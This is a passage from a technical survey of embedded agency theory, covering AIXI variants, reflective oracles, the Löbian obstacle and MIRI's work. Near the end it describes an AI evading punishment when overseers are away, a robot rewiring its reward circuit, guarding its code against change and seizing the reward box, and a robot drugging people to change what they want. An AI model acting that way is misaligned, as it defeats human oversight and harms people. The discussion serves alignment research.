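Recent reinforcement learning research has returned to agents computed by their environment, but for a different reason. According to the "big world hypothesis", the world is so much larger than any agent that the agent can't learn a final solution and does better to keep adapting. Researchers usually model this by limiting the agent's memory or computation by hand. In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, Lewandowski and colleagues instead derive the limit from embedding, since an agent inside a world must be smaller than the world.

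They assume, as Orseau and Ring did not, that the environment can simulate any algorithm and follows the same local rule everywhere. The Game of Life meets both conditions, and under its rule each cell's next state depends only on the current states of that cell and its eight neighbours. The agent is a finite automaton made of some of the cells, with input cells, output cells, an internal state, and fixed rules for updating that state and producing outputs.

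Lewandowski and colleagues then prove when such an agent has a boundary. If its input cells are exactly the outside cells that can affect its internal state over some number of ticks, the agent relates to the rest of the grid as in ordinary reinforcement learning. It receives observations, updates its memory and acts in a world it sees only in part. The dualistic picture can therefore accurately describe an agent inside the world.

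This is more than the 2012 paper offers, but it doesn't exclude stones. As the paper notes, every finite block of cells in a world with a local rule has a boundary of this kind, and a block that never changes is an automaton with a constant output. Death is also treated like any other change of state, because a glider that wrecks the agent arrives through the input cells and the wreckage is the automaton's next state.

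The results about capacity are more distinctive. An agent with ten on/off cells of internal state has 1,024 possible states, so if its input stays constant, it must start repeating itself within 1,024 updates. There are therefore some behaviours it cannot produce, however it is programmed. The environment may also need several ticks to simulate one step of the agent, so the agent cannot follow events as fast as they happen.

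Lewandowski and colleagues say that Orseau and Ring "did not consider the problem of learning under limited capacity". This is a little unfair, because Orseau and Ring's definition limits the length of the initial program and lets the environment restrict how much the program computes. But they proved nothing about how an agent should learn within those limits.

To prove something, the newer paper specifies what the agent is after. It calls the objective interactivity:

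$$\mathbb{I} = K(\text{future behaviour}) - K(\text{future behaviour} \mid \text{past behaviour})$$

$K$ is again the length of the shortest program that produces the sequence. An agent that outputs endless zeros scores close to 0, because its future is simple even without knowing its past. An agent that chooses its outputs by tossing coins also scores close to 0, because its past doesn't help to predict its future. A high score requires behaviour that is complicated but predictable from past experience. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that the highest possible score rises with the agent's capacity, and that an agent seeking interactivity does worse if it stops learning.

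No such theorem could hold for every utility function in the 2012 definition. A heart surrounded by well-placed eaters might do best without learning anything. The newer result depends on the choice of objective, especially in the practical version, where the researchers measure interactivity as the difference between the prediction errors of a frozen copy of the agent and those of the agent that keeps learning. If the part that makes predictions stops learning, the errors are identical and the score is 0 by construction. Lewandowski and colleagues describe the link between interactivity and the ability to adapt as a speculative "thesis".

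Lewandowski and colleagues also ran experiments with neural networks that chose actions to keep this score high. Deep networks with only linear layers succeeded, and adding layers helped much more than widening them. Ordinary nonlinear networks collapsed and produced actions with no predictable pattern. These agents had no surroundings, since each observed only its own previous action. The experiments therefore test continual learning, not embedding. They also say they are not suggesting anyone program an agent in the Game of Life.

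## Can an agent inside the world reason about itself?

Orseau and Ring's final definition ranks programs from outside the world. Fallenstein and Soares ask how an agent inside the world could use that definition to choose its own successor. The agent has to treat the successor as part of the environment and work out what the successor will do. If the successor reasons by the same methods as the agent, the agent has to decide how far to trust those methods.

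### Acting only with a proof

Fallenstein and Soares reduce the model to a single step, in which the agent makes one observation $o$ and takes one action $a$. The action includes the state in which the agent leaves its own memory, so keeping or rewriting its code is part of the action. A function $EU(o,a)$ gives the expected utility of each action. The agent has a definition of this function in the language of set theory but may be unable to calculate its values.

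Their agent has a fallback policy, which supplies a safe default such as doing nothing, and a clever component called the suggester, which the designers do not fully trust. The suggester proposes an action together with a formal proof, in some theory $T$, that

$$EU(o,a) \ge EU(o, \text{fallback}(o))$$

$T$ could be ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. If a verifier finds the proof valid, the agent takes the suggested action. Otherwise, it uses the fallback. Anyone who believes that the theorems of $T$ are true can conclude that this agent never does worse than its fallback, however strange the suggester is.

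Now suppose that the suggested action installs a successor of the same design, with its own suggester and fallback. The value of installing it is

$$EU(o,a) = P(*)\,U_* + \sum_{o'} P(o')\,U(o', \text{successor}(o'))$$

where $o'$ is the successor's observation. The symbol $*$ stands for any event that breaks the boundary between agent and world, so that the next step no longer consists of the successor observing something and responding. All such events share one utility, $U_*$.

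For example, suppose the agent's current fallback is worth 0.5, and its successor's fallback would be worth 0.6 after any observation. Suppose also that the boundary breaks with probability 0.1, an outcome worth 0.2. If the successor only ever used its fallback, installing the successor would be worth 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.56, more than the current 0.5. The successor's suggester ought to raise this value, but the agent needs a proof that the suggester won't lower it before it can accept the rewrite.

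### The Löbian obstacle

The proof looks easy at first. By inspecting the successor's code, the agent can show that the successor will either take its fallback action or take an action that comes with a proof, in the successor's theory $T'$, of being at least as good. In the fallback case there is nothing left to show. Otherwise the agent has to get from "$T'$ contains a proof that this action is at least as good" to "this action is at least as good". It therefore needs a principle of trust,

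$$T \vdash \Box_{T'}\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$$

which says that $T$ proves, for each statement $\varphi$, that if $\varphi$ has a proof in $T'$ then $\varphi$ is true.

The theory $T$ is inconsistent if the successor keeps the same theory, so that $T' = T$, which is the natural choice. When $\varphi$ is the statement 0 = 1, the principle becomes "if $T$ proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", which is equivalent to the consistency of $T$. Gödel showed that no consistent theory of this strength can prove its own consistency, so $T$ can prove the principle only if $T$ is inconsistent. An inconsistent theory proves every statement, including that any given action is better than any other.

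Restricting the principle to statements about utility does not help, because of a theorem Martin Löb published in 1955. If $T$ proves $\Box_T\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$ for some statement $\varphi$, then $T$ already proves $\varphi$. The proof adds "$\varphi$ is false" to $T$ as a new axiom. In the enlarged theory, the trust principle implies that $T$ has no proof of $\varphi$. Since $T$ proves $\varphi$ exactly when adding "$\varphi$ is false" leads to a contradiction, the enlarged theory thus proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem it is therefore inconsistent, so $T$ proves $\varphi$.

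For the agent, $\varphi$ is the statement that a given action is at least as good as the successor's fallback. $T$ would prove this about every action, implying that no policy is worse than the fallback. In the example, $T$ would prove that an action worth 0 is at least as good as one worth 0.6.

If both versions use plain ZFC and the agent does not use the principle, it avoids this disaster but cannot finish its proof, so it cannot justify even an obviously safe rewrite, such as one that only speeds up the suggester. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had called this difficulty the Löbian obstacle in 2013.

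### The button that nobody presses

Fallenstein and Soares use an example they call the procrastination paradox to argue that these difficulties are more than a quirk of formal logic. An agent wants a certain button pressed and does not care when. At each step it can press the button or wait and face the same choice again with the same code. Pressing is worth 1 and is the agent's fallback.

Suppose an agent trusts its successor's proofs. It reasons that if it waits, then at the next step it will either press the button or have proved that the button will get pressed even if it waits again. It trusts that any such proof is correct, so it concludes that the button will get pressed either way and that waiting is as good as pressing now. It therefore waits. At the next step nothing has changed, so it reasons the same way and waits again. It never presses the button, although at every step it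 had an argument that the button would get pressed.

An agent that uses plain ZFC cannot complete this argument, so it presses the button instead. The obstacle that blocks safe rewrites also blocks this mistake, so a good way around the obstacle must still prevent the mistake. The informal reasoning requires only enough trust in the successor. A system that Christiano and others built on probabilities instead of proofs has almost the same paradox.

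The informal argument would fail if delay reduced the value of pressing. If each step of waiting multiplied that value by 0.9, an agent that trusted its successor would be guaranteed only 0.9 from waiting, compared with 1 from pressing immediately. Orseau and Ring's horizon function imposes this kind of penalty, since its weights have a finite sum. The penalty would not help an agent with $T' = T$, however, because an inconsistent theory will prove that waiting is better anyway.

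### Seven rewrites, or an endless series

The simplest way past the obstacle is for each successor to use a weaker theory. Let $T_0$ be ZFC, and let each $T_{n+1}$ be $T_n$ plus the principle that whatever $T_n$ proves is true. An agent using $T_7$ can then trust a successor using $T_6$, which can trust one using $T_5$, and so on. After seven rewrites, the agent uses ZFC and cannot justify another rewrite by the same argument. Starting from a higher number would allow more rewrites, but still only finitely many, and each generation could prove less than the one before. Fallenstein and Soares consider this approach unsatisfactory.

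They consider another result of Fallenstein's more promising. It provides an infinite sequence of theories that prove only true statements, in which each $T_n$ trusts the next theory, $T_{n+1}$, for a restricted class of statements. The index now increases with each rewrite, so the rewrites never have to stop. The class contains statements of the form "for every $\ell$, $\psi(\ell)$", where a computer can check $\psi$ for each $\ell$. One example is "for every time $\ell$, the AI has not destroyed the world by time $\ell$". The claim that a button will eventually get pressed does not have this form, since no finite amount of waiting could refute it.

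Comparisons of utility over an endless future do not seem to have this form either, but discounting gives them one. If utility is at most 1 at every step, a plan can earn no more after step $n$ than the weight the later steps carry. The new plan is therefore at least as good as the old one exactly when, for every $n$ and $m$,

$$\sum_{t \le n} \gamma_t\, U_{\text{new}}(t) + \sum_{t > n} \gamma_t \;\ge\; \sum_{t \le m} \gamma_t\, U_{\text{old}}(t)$$

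The left side is the utility from the new plan's first $n$ steps plus the most that later steps could add. The right side is the utility from the old plan's first $m$ steps. A computer can check each case if it can calculate the expected utilities. This excludes an agent whose beliefs follow the universal prior, which no computer can calculate exactly. Fallenstein and Soares only sketch the rest of the proof and leave a fully satisfying solution as an open problem.

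### What this means for the Gödel machine

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is almost a suggester-verifier agent. Its fallback is to continue unchanged as a machine that searches for proofs. So it meets the Löbian obstacle whenever it considers a successor with the same theory, and could overcome the obstacle by accepting only successors with weaker theories.

Fallenstein and Soares describe a further problem. The machine must prove that rewriting itself is strictly better than staying as it is. If it stays as it is, it will act on its own later proofs, and it cannot prove that its theory is consistent. If the theory were inconsistent, the suggester might find a bogus proof that recommends the best possible policy. The machine cannot rule this out, so Fallenstein and Soares conclude that it cannot prove any action strictly better than staying as it is.

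That conclusion seems too broad. Suppose an offer expires at the next step, and nothing the machine could do later would make up for losing it. The machine can then prove that acting now is better without any information about its later proofs. But the objection does apply to ordinary improvements, because their advantage depends on what the present version would otherwise do.

Fallenstein and Soares do not expect real systems to reason about the physical world by formal proof. They defend the setting because logic is a natural tool for reasoning about source code, and because they expect similar problems to appear in other frameworks.

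### An oracle that may answer at random

Researchers at MIRI also tried keeping AIXI's inputs and outputs while letting it consider worlds that contain agents as powerful as itself. Giving AIXI's hypotheses more computing power is not enough alone. To predict every ordinary program without getting stuck, a predictor needs a halting oracle, an imaginary device that reveals whether a program will ever stop. But a halting oracle only covers programs that do not use one, so the predictor is still outside the class of things it can predict.

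The problem is sharpest in matching pennies if both players are programs that can read each other's code. Each tries to simulate the other, which is simulating it in turn, and neither finishes. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, escape the loop with an oracle that may answer some questions at random. A program can ask it whether a program $M$ outputs 1 with probability greater than $p$, and $M$ may consult the same oracle. In the general form that later papers use, the oracle $O$ has to satisfy two rules:

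$$P(M = 1) > p \;\Rightarrow\; O(M,p) = 1$$

$$P(M = 0) > 1 - p \;\Rightarrow\; O(M,p) = 0$$

In all other cases it can give either answer, with any probability. If $M$ always stops and outputs 0 or 1, the only such case is when the probability of a 1 is exactly $p$.

This small freedom is enough to avoid the standard paradox. Consider a program that queries the oracle on whether the program will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then outputs the opposite of the oracle's answer. Let $q$ be the probability that the oracle answers 1, so the program outputs 1 with probability $1-q$. If $q$ were below 1/2, the program would output 1 more often than not, and the rules would force $q$ to be 1. If $q$ were above 1/2, they would force it to be 0. So $q$ must be exactly 1/2, where the rules allow any answer. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that a single oracle can satisfy the rules for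 every program at once.

An agent with two actions can make its decision with one question. It constructs a program that outputs 1 with probability

$$\frac{u(1) - u(0) + 1}{2}$$

where $u(1)$ and $u(0)$ are the utilities that would follow from actions 1 and 0, and asks whether this probability exceeds 1/2. If action 0 is worth 0.8 and action 1 is worth 0.6, the probability is 0.4, so the oracle returns 0 and the agent takes action 0. The program that models the world can contain other agents which use the same oracle, and nobody has to list them as players.

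When such agents meet in a game, they play a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In matching pennies, each agent chooses heads half the time, and the randomness comes from the oracle's random answers. If a game has several equilibria, which one they play depends on which oracle they use.

### Reflective AIXI

*Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* (Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor, 2015) gives AIXI's hypotheses, which are programs, access to a reflective oracle. Some of these programs may still run forever without printing their next bit. The oracle fills these gaps by answering questions that narrow down a probability for that bit, first whether it is above 0.5, then whether it is above 0.25 or 0.75, depending on the answer, and so on. The completed program always prints a bit, and neither 0 nor 1 becomes less likely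 than it was.

The resulting predictor can run on a machine with the oracle, so it is one of its own hypotheses. It learns to predict any environment that such a machine can run, even one that always outputs the bit to which the predictor assigns the lower probability. In that environment, it settles on a probability of 1/2. Reflective AIXI uses such predictions to choose actions. If it learns that it shares a world with other agents like itself, they play roughly a Nash equilibrium.

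Filling the gaps also removes the missing probability that Martin and colleagues interpret as a chance of death. Reflective AIXI can therefore predict the loss of its body, but it always expects more observations afterward.

Fallenstein and colleagues acknowledged in their conference talk that the real world contains no reflective oracles. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, showed that a computer can still approximate one. Their algorithm builds a table of answers to the first $k$ questions, accurate to within about $2^{-k}$, and runs the relevant programs for $k$ steps to check that the table breaks no rule so far. It then extends the table to one more question, revising earlier answers if no extension works. The answers eventually settle, although nobody can tell when, so the oracle is called limit-computable. The result also implies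 that a reflective oracle cannot serve as a halting oracle, because its random answers reveal too little information. The algorithm is impractical, since there are about $10^{30}$ possible tables for just ten questions.

Kalai and Lehrer proved in 1993 that players who learn by Bayes's rule in a repeated game end up close to a Nash equilibrium, as long as each gives some probability to the strategies the others actually follow. This condition is the "grain of truth" in the paper's title. It is hard to guarantee because the best response to a class of strategies often lies outside the class. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, for example, one class contains the strategies that cooperate until a set time, or until the other player defects, and defect from then on. The best response to any mixture of these is also in the class. If tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move, is added,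 the best response can lie outside it. Leike and colleagues constructed a much larger class that contains every computable strategy and the best responses to beliefs about the class itself.

In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) write that the 2016 paper did not fully state or prove the solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and they give a complete proof. Leike and Taylor are among the co-authors.

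An agent that can represent the other players may still fail to learn to play well against them. Leike and colleagues describe two agents playing matching pennies without knowing it. One repeats heads, heads, tails, and the other always plays heads. The second agent wins only a third of the rounds and could win all of them by playing tails, tails, heads. But it never tries anything except heads, because its prior gives a very high probability to worlds where doing so leads to zero reward forever. Agents that use Thompson sampling avoid this problem. They draw a hypothesis at random according to its current probability, act on it for a while and then draw again, so they explore enough to approach an equilibrium.

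The agents must also share one oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this assumption hard to justify for separate players, but more reasonable for a single agent that uses the oracle to model both itself and its environment.

### An agent that predicts its own behaviour

In 2023, Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, proposed an agent that does not plan at all beyond its next action. They call it Self-AIXI. It learns about its own policy in the same way as it learns about the environment, by starting with many candidates and giving more weight to those that predict its actions well. If $\zeta$ is the resulting prediction of its own behaviour and $\xi$ its prediction of the environment, the agent chooses

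$$\pi_S(h) = \arg\max_a\, Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a)$$

where $Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a)$ is the reward it expects if it takes action $a$ now and behaves as $\zeta$ predicts afterwards. The chosen action is at least as good as the behaviour the agent predicted for itself. It then becomes part of the history from which the agent learns what to expect of itself, so the predicted behaviour should gradually improve.

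Like Self-AIXI, Orseau and Ring's self-modifying agents of 2011 chose only their next action. But they worked out their later behaviour from the program they were about to install, while Self-AIXI infers its later behaviour from its past.

Catt and colleagues wanted to explain why it works to train a system to predict the moves that its own search finds, as DeepMind did with its game-playing program MuZero. They were not trying to put the agent in its world. In their experiments, a scaled-down Self-AIXI beat a scaled-down AIXI in three environments and did equally well in two. They also proved that Self-AIXI's expected performance approaches AIXI's, assuming mainly that the agent's own policy is among the candidates and that the agent is "sensible off-policy", which limits how badly it can misjudge the results of actions it does not take.

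Wyeth and colleagues met the first requirement with reflective oracles. The other requirement is more troublesome. Wyeth (2025) argues in *Unbounded Embedded Agency* that it practically assumes the conclusion, and gives an example called "sink or swim". An agent on an island wants to reach another island and is an excellent swimmer, so its best plan is to jump in and swim. But it has never jumped in before and is not certain that it would swim rather than let itself sink. It may therefore never jump, and so never find out that it would have swum.

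The lever machine shows how this can affect exploration. Suppose ten cycles are left, and Self-AIXI expects to choose by coin toss in the last nine.

| First pull | AIXI | Self-AIXI, expecting coin tosses afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 6.32 | 3.8 |
| Left | 6.24, by trying the right lever next | 4.2 |

AIXI tries the right lever because it is sure it will make good use of what it learns. Self-AIXI does not expect to use the information, so it assigns the information no value.

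### Predicting actions and observations together

Self-AIXI still keeps separate beliefs about itself and about the world. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter study joint AIXI, a more direct approach that applies the universal prior to the whole history, so that each program in the prior outputs both actions and observations. Researchers had generally assumed that this agent would fail, but apparently nobody had analysed it in detail.

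Joint AIXI treats the agent's actions as evidence about which program is running the world, while AIXI treats them only as inputs. If one program gave the agent's latest action a probability of 1 and another gave it 1/2, the first program's weight doubles relative to the second's. A program can therefore gain weight by predicting actions well, even if it is worse at predicting observations.

This matters because joint AIXI's own choices need not be computable, and if they aren't, no program in its prior describes them properly. Wyeth and Hutter consider the worst case, in which an adversary picks the actions. They use about the simplest environment possible, where the agent chooses 0 or 1 and receives the same number as its reward. AIXI learns this quickly, because a very short program copies its input. For joint AIXI, they show that under some sequence of actions, the probability its predictor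 gives to the correct observation falls short of 1 by more than some fixed margin infinitely often.

Rescaling the predictions at every step so that they add up to 1 fixes this. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the rescaled predictor learns any deterministic environment, whatever the actions are, as long as the interaction continues forever. In the copying environment, the wrong observation's share therefore shrinks to zero after rescaling, so the original shortfall must be probability assigned to no observation. Martin and colleagues interpret this missing probability as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. On that interpretation, joint AIXI would repeatedly consider that it might be about to die, in an environment where it never does.

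It is unclear whether joint AIXI would ever get into this state by its own choices. In the copying environment, the best policy is to choose 1 every time, and the predictor learns such a simple sequence easily. The sequences that cause trouble are all incomputable. Wyeth and Hutter leave this question open, along with the case of random environments, where they doubt that rescaling is enough.

### Learning that the world can change one's actions

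Wyeth's essay combines these ideas in an agent called self-reflective AIXI. The agent predicts actions and observations together, uses a reflective oracle so that its hypotheses cover its own behaviour, and plans one step ahead. With the oracle, it makes surprisingly little difference whether the agent starts with joint beliefs or with Self-AIXI's separate ones, because each kind of belief gives some weight to the other. An agent that begins by treating itself as separate from the world can therefore learn that it is not, and vice versa.

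Predicting its own actions helps an agent when something interferes with its choices. Wyeth uses Samuel Alexander's example of a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site. Radiation in some rooms flips bits in the robot's computer and makes it misbehave. Suppose cleaning a contaminated room properly earns a reward of 1, misbehaving there earns 0, and the radiation makes the robot misbehave on half its visits. A safe room earns 0.6. AIXI's history contains bad actions and bad results from the contaminated room, but AIXI always plans to take good actions next time, so it keeps valuing the room at 1. An agent that predicts its own actions learns to value the room at 0.5 and goes to the safe one.

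This is the kind of damage that Orseau said a dualistic agent could not foresee. Self-reflective AIXI can also represent the kind of death he and Ring had in mind. If a room permanently replaced the agent's choices with a fixed action, the agent could learn from similar cases to predict that it would be useless there, and so avoid the room.

An agent that can learn that it will misbehave can also wrongly expect to misbehave. Planning a whole sequence of actions in advance would solve this problem in "sink or swim", but the agent could then no longer foresee interference. Wyeth tried to prove that an agent behaves nearly optimally if it is nearly certain that it will keep choosing actions by its present rule. Wyeth has since marked the theorem as broken and doubts that it is true as stated. The proof does not account for the possibility that the agent undervalues actions it does not take.

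Another open question is what happens if such an agent reads its own source code. It would presumably become almost certain of its next action, and would then have to evaluate the alternatives by supposing that something nearly impossible had happened. The calculation stays well defined because the agent gives every finite history a probability above 0, but the answers may not be sensible.

Meulemans and colleagues developed a similar agent, embedded AIXI, to study groups of agents that learn about each other. They object to joint AIXI that its interactions with a computable environment can fall outside its own hypotheses, and they use a variant of the reflective oracle to avoid this. They also explain why this agent has reason to treat its own choice as evidence of its twin's. Under a prior that favours short programs, the evidence in favour of a link between a policy $\pi$ and an environment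 $\nu$ is roughly

$$K(\pi) + K(\nu) - K(\pi,\nu)$$

bits, where $K(\pi,\nu)$ is the length of the shortest description of the two together. If an agent takes 1,000 bits to describe and its environment consists mainly of a copy of it, two separate descriptions need about 2,000 bits, but a joint one needs little more than 1,000. So the prior strongly favours worlds in which similar agents share their code. Meulemans and colleagues prove that such links exist under every prior of this kind, while presenting the formula itself as informal. Agents built as in *Reflective Oracles* ignore these links and consider only what their own action causes, so they defect against their twins in the prisoner's dilemma.

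### Rewriting, destruction and limited computation

These agents differ in how much of Orseau and Ring's problem they cover.

| Agent | Can something rewrite it? | Can the world destroy it? | Can it run short of computation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggester-verifier | It can rewrite itself; outside interference is part of the single outcome $*$ | Only as part of $*$ | If the suggester finds no proof, the fallback acts |
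| Reflective AIXI | No | Only its body | No |
| Self-AIXI | No | Only its body | No |
| Joint AIXI | No | Its body, or its experience through missing probability | No |
| Self-reflective AIXI | The world can override its actions, and it can learn to predict this | Its body, or its control over its actions | No |
| Embedded AIXI | Not considered | Through missing probability in its predictions of its own actions | No |

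Meulemans and colleagues explicitly leave out changes to the agent's policy, whether the agent or the environment makes them. The other designs descended from AIXI also fix the rule for choosing actions from the start. Self-reflective AIXI comes closest to an exception, but the radiation only replaces the rule's output. Something outside the world still computes the rule at every step, as in Orseau and Ring's 2011 papers.

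None of the AIXI variants has to finish computing before its environment changes. Wyeth and Hutter call reflective AIXI "an excellent (and perhaps underappreciated) approach to embeddedness", but they consider its unlimited computation a serious limitation, which makes it unclear how the agent would handle self-improvement. An agent with unlimited computing power gains nothing from a faster version of its own code. It would also never need a calculator or a scratchpad, so the theory does little to explain when a real agent should use them. Wyeth at first hoped to describe an AIXI-like agent that gives a few bits of advice to a weaker reasoner, but no longer expects the theory of AIXI to deal directly with limited computation.

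## How does MIRI's account of embedded agents compare?

Orseau and Ring defined the best program to put into a world. Researchers at MIRI were also dissatisfied with AIXI, but they asked how an agent already inside the world could reason well. Much of their work is a list of things such an agent must do but nobody can yet describe precisely.

### From AIXI's blind spots to embedded agency

Bensinger (2014), in *The Problem with AIXI*, presents Yudkowsky's arguments, with some additions, as a conversation with a fictional defender of AIXI. The defender proposes to solve the anvil problem by training AIXI, punishing it slightly whenever it moves towards a cliff until it learns to keep away. Bensinger replies that programmers can only punish an agent for approaching dangers they recognise. AIXI might also suspect that a large reward lies at the bottom of the cliff and accept a few small punishments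 to find out. It might also learn that the punishments come from people with their hands near a button, and correctly predict that it could go to the edge unpunished when they were away.

Bensinger traces these failures to AIXI's hypotheses, each of which is a program that sends observations to something outside itself. A person who sees someone else die in a fall can infer that the fall would kill them too, because the two people are the same kind of thing. AIXI can model people's brains, but it has no hypothesis in which its own reasoning is a physical process like theirs. Bensinger's proposal, "bridge hypotheses", would have an agent guess how the world works and, separately, which physical events in it are the agent's own experiences. Bensinger calls the proposal "still informal".

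The essay also overstates its case when it says that AIXI can never conclude that it will die. Wyeth objects in a comment that AIXI's prior includes programs that stop producing output, which account for the prior's missing probability. Bensinger had told another commenter that such a program predicts the end of everything, not a world that continues without AIXI. Wyeth also reports Hutter's opinion that the anvil problem will not matter in practice, because an agent with a camera can watch its own hand write and so learn about nearly all of its hardware.

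Also in 2014, Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein built Botworld, a grid world for studying such problems. Its robots carry small computers and can read one another's programs, take one another apart and build new robots from the pieces. In one game, a robot with goods worth $1 meets a robot with goods worth $100. The second robot will trade only if it can see that the first eight registers of the other's memory contain a simple program that is certain to hand over the goods.

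Soares pointed out that AIXItl, a computable version of AIXI that considers only programs up to a fixed length and running time, could never win this game. It controls the register that moves the robot but not the ones that hold its own code, so it cannot make the required promise, however long it trains. A short program written for the game gets the $100. If someone connected AIXItl's output to its code, it would probably wreck itself, because it has no model of what a rewrite would do. One reader suggested restoring AIXItl from a backup after each program it writes. This would let it rewrite its registers, but its designers would be protecting it from damage it can't predict.

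Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, asks what a theory of embedded agents would have to specify. Solomonoff's prediction problem consists of a set of environments, a way to score a predictor in each, and a weight for each. Soares finds all three unsettled when the environment computes the agent. Most computable environments don't contain a given program, and it is hard to define what containing one means. An agent might also improve its predictions by making the environment more predictable, and the theory would have to specify whether that counts as success.

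Restricting the agent to small hypotheses doesn't help. An agent that runs every short program for up to $t$ steps per turn needs more than $t$ steps per turn itself. The world that contains it needs at least as many, which is over the limit, so the agent gives its own existence a probability of zero.

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, sort these and other difficulties into four overlapping groups:

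- Decision theory asks how an agent can compare possible actions when its choice is just another fact about the world.
- Embedded world-models are about forming useful beliefs about a world that contains the agent and is too large to fit inside it.
- Robust delegation is the problem of building, or growing into, something more capable that still pursues the original goals.
- Subsystem alignment means keeping an agent's own parts from working against it, including parts that arise by accident when it searches for solutions.

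### Choosing from outside and from within

| | Orseau and Ring, 2012 | MIRI |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses? | A designer, once, before the program runs | The agent, repeatedly, while the world goes on |
| What does the chooser know? | $\rho$, a probability for everything that could follow | Only part of the world, and only some consequences of its own beliefs |
| What happens to self-reference? | The chosen program deals with it, or doesn't | It is a central problem |
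| Where does the agent end? | At the edge of the initial bits, and after that perhaps nowhere | The agent may have to work this out |

The five-and-ten problem shows why the first row matters. An agent that knows its own code and how the world works can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It searches for a proof of what it would get from each choice. If it finds a proof that the $5 is better, it takes the $5. Otherwise, it takes the $10.

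Let $P$ be the statement "if I take the $5 I get 5, and if I take the $10 I get 0". If $P$ had a proof, the agent would find it and take the $5. The first half of $P$ would then be true. The second half would be true too, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition is true. This reasoning can be formalized in the agent's theory, so the theory proves that if $P$ has a proof, $P$ is true. By Löb's theorem, it therefore proves $P$. An agent that searches long enough finds the proof and takes the $5.

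Orseau and Ring's designer doesn't have this problem, because a program that takes the $5 earns 5 and one that takes the $10 earns 10, so the program that takes the $10 ranks higher. Demski and Garrabrant agree that the answer is easy from outside. But they argue that anyone who can consider putting different agents into the problem has already divided the world into an agent and a hole where the agent fits, "which is most of the work". An agent inside the world has to make that division itself. They object to the 2012 definition for the same reason, because it relies on "a sort of super-intelligent designer who thinks about reality from outside".

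The outside view can also give better decisions. In another of their examples, Alice draws a high or a low card and may show it to Bob, who then states his probability $p$ that the card is high. Alice loses $p^2$ dollars. Bob cannot see her face but is good at predicting how she reasons. If she always shows low cards, he concludes that a hidden card is high, so she loses nothing half the time and $1 the other half, an average of 50 cents. If she never shows a card, he says 1/2 and she loses 25 cents every time. But once she holds a low card, showing it costs her nothing, so an agent that decides only after looking will show it.

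A designer who chooses Alice's program before the deal, knowing that Bob can predict it, will choose one that never shows a card. The 2012 definition selects such a program too, because it ranks programs before they have observed anything. Updateless decision theory, which MIRI's researchers have studied, builds a similar commitment into the agent, which does whatever its earlier self would have considered wisest. Demski and Garrabrant caution that the earlier self must foresee every situation, which a mind much smaller than the world cannot do.

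In the 2012 definition, $\rho$ supplies this foresight. Soares objects that a definition that takes our beliefs about the world as an input tells us little about how to form them. Choosing a $\rho$ close to a universal prior, which assumes very little, doesn't fully answer this objection, because in many of that prior's worlds the program would sit unused or be overwritten before it ever ran. The designers would at least have to add the knowledge that their computer will run the code they load, so they would still face Soares's question about which worlds contain a given program.

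MIRI's agent has less knowledge to work with. Even if it knew the exact laws of physics, it could work out only a few of their consequences. Demski and Garrabrant call this logical uncertainty. Standard probability theory does not easily accommodate it, because the theory assumes that a reasoner knows everything its beliefs imply.

The 2012 definition handles one of Soares's own examples well. In the Heating Up game, an agent faces a box of ten prizes. It can take one prize, or do a long calculation that opens the box and wins all ten. A thermometer in the box destroys the prizes if the agent gets too hot. Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence cannot include this game, because its environments respond only to an agent's actions, not to the heat produced by choosing them. In the space-time embedded model, the environment runs the program, so the heat is one of the program's effects. A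 program that can open the box slowly enough to stay cool therefore ranks higher.

The two accounts also differ on the agent's boundary. Orseau and Ring let it disappear after the first step, since the utility function can score any part of the world. MIRI's agent still has to decide, so it needs to know which events count as its decisions. If two robots run the same code and have had the same experiences, it is unclear whether each should choose as if it controlled both.

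Botworld falls between the two. A robot's computer is a basic object in the game, with a boundary that other robots can break. But the player, who is not a robot, chooses one robot's starting program and is scored on the value of the goods that robots are carrying in the player's home square at the end. This is very close to the 2012 definition, with the starting program as $\pi_1$, the game's rules as $\rho$ and the value of the goods as utility. MIRI's researchers also took the designer's viewpoint when they wanted to compare programs.

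### A robot that can edit its rewards and its code

Suppose a warehouse robot gets a reward for each parcel it delivers, and it can rewire the circuit that reports the reward and rewrite its own program.

In Ring and Orseau's terms, the circuit is a delusion box. A reward-seeking robot will set it to the maximum and ignore the parcels. It will also guard its code against changes, unless they would preserve the maximum reward. A knowledge-seeking robot would leave the circuit alone, but it wouldn't care about parcels either. Under the 2012 definition, a program that rewires the circuit ranks high if the company's utility function reads the circuit, and low if the function counts delivered parcels.

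Demski and Garrabrant also expect a reward-seeker to seize its reward, and they look for a design that wouldn't. The company could build a box into the robot that issues the rewards and punishes tampering, but the robot would still gain by taking over the box. Daniel Dewey proposed a way of evaluating plans in 2011 that removes this incentive. The robot scores each future it imagines with its present utility function. If that function counts parcels, a future with a rewired circuit and no deliveries scores badly. The realistic agents that Everitt and colleagues describe judge rewrites of their code the same way.

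The company still has to write that function and then match it to the robot's model of the world, which is Hibbard's problem. Soares shows how hard this matching is even for a goal with an exact physical description, such as making diamond, which consists of carbon atoms each bonded to four others. The physics the robot eventually learns may not contain anything that matches our idea of an atom. The company could have the robot learn what people want instead, but the robot might then change what they want, for instance by giving them a drug that makes them care only about getting more of it.

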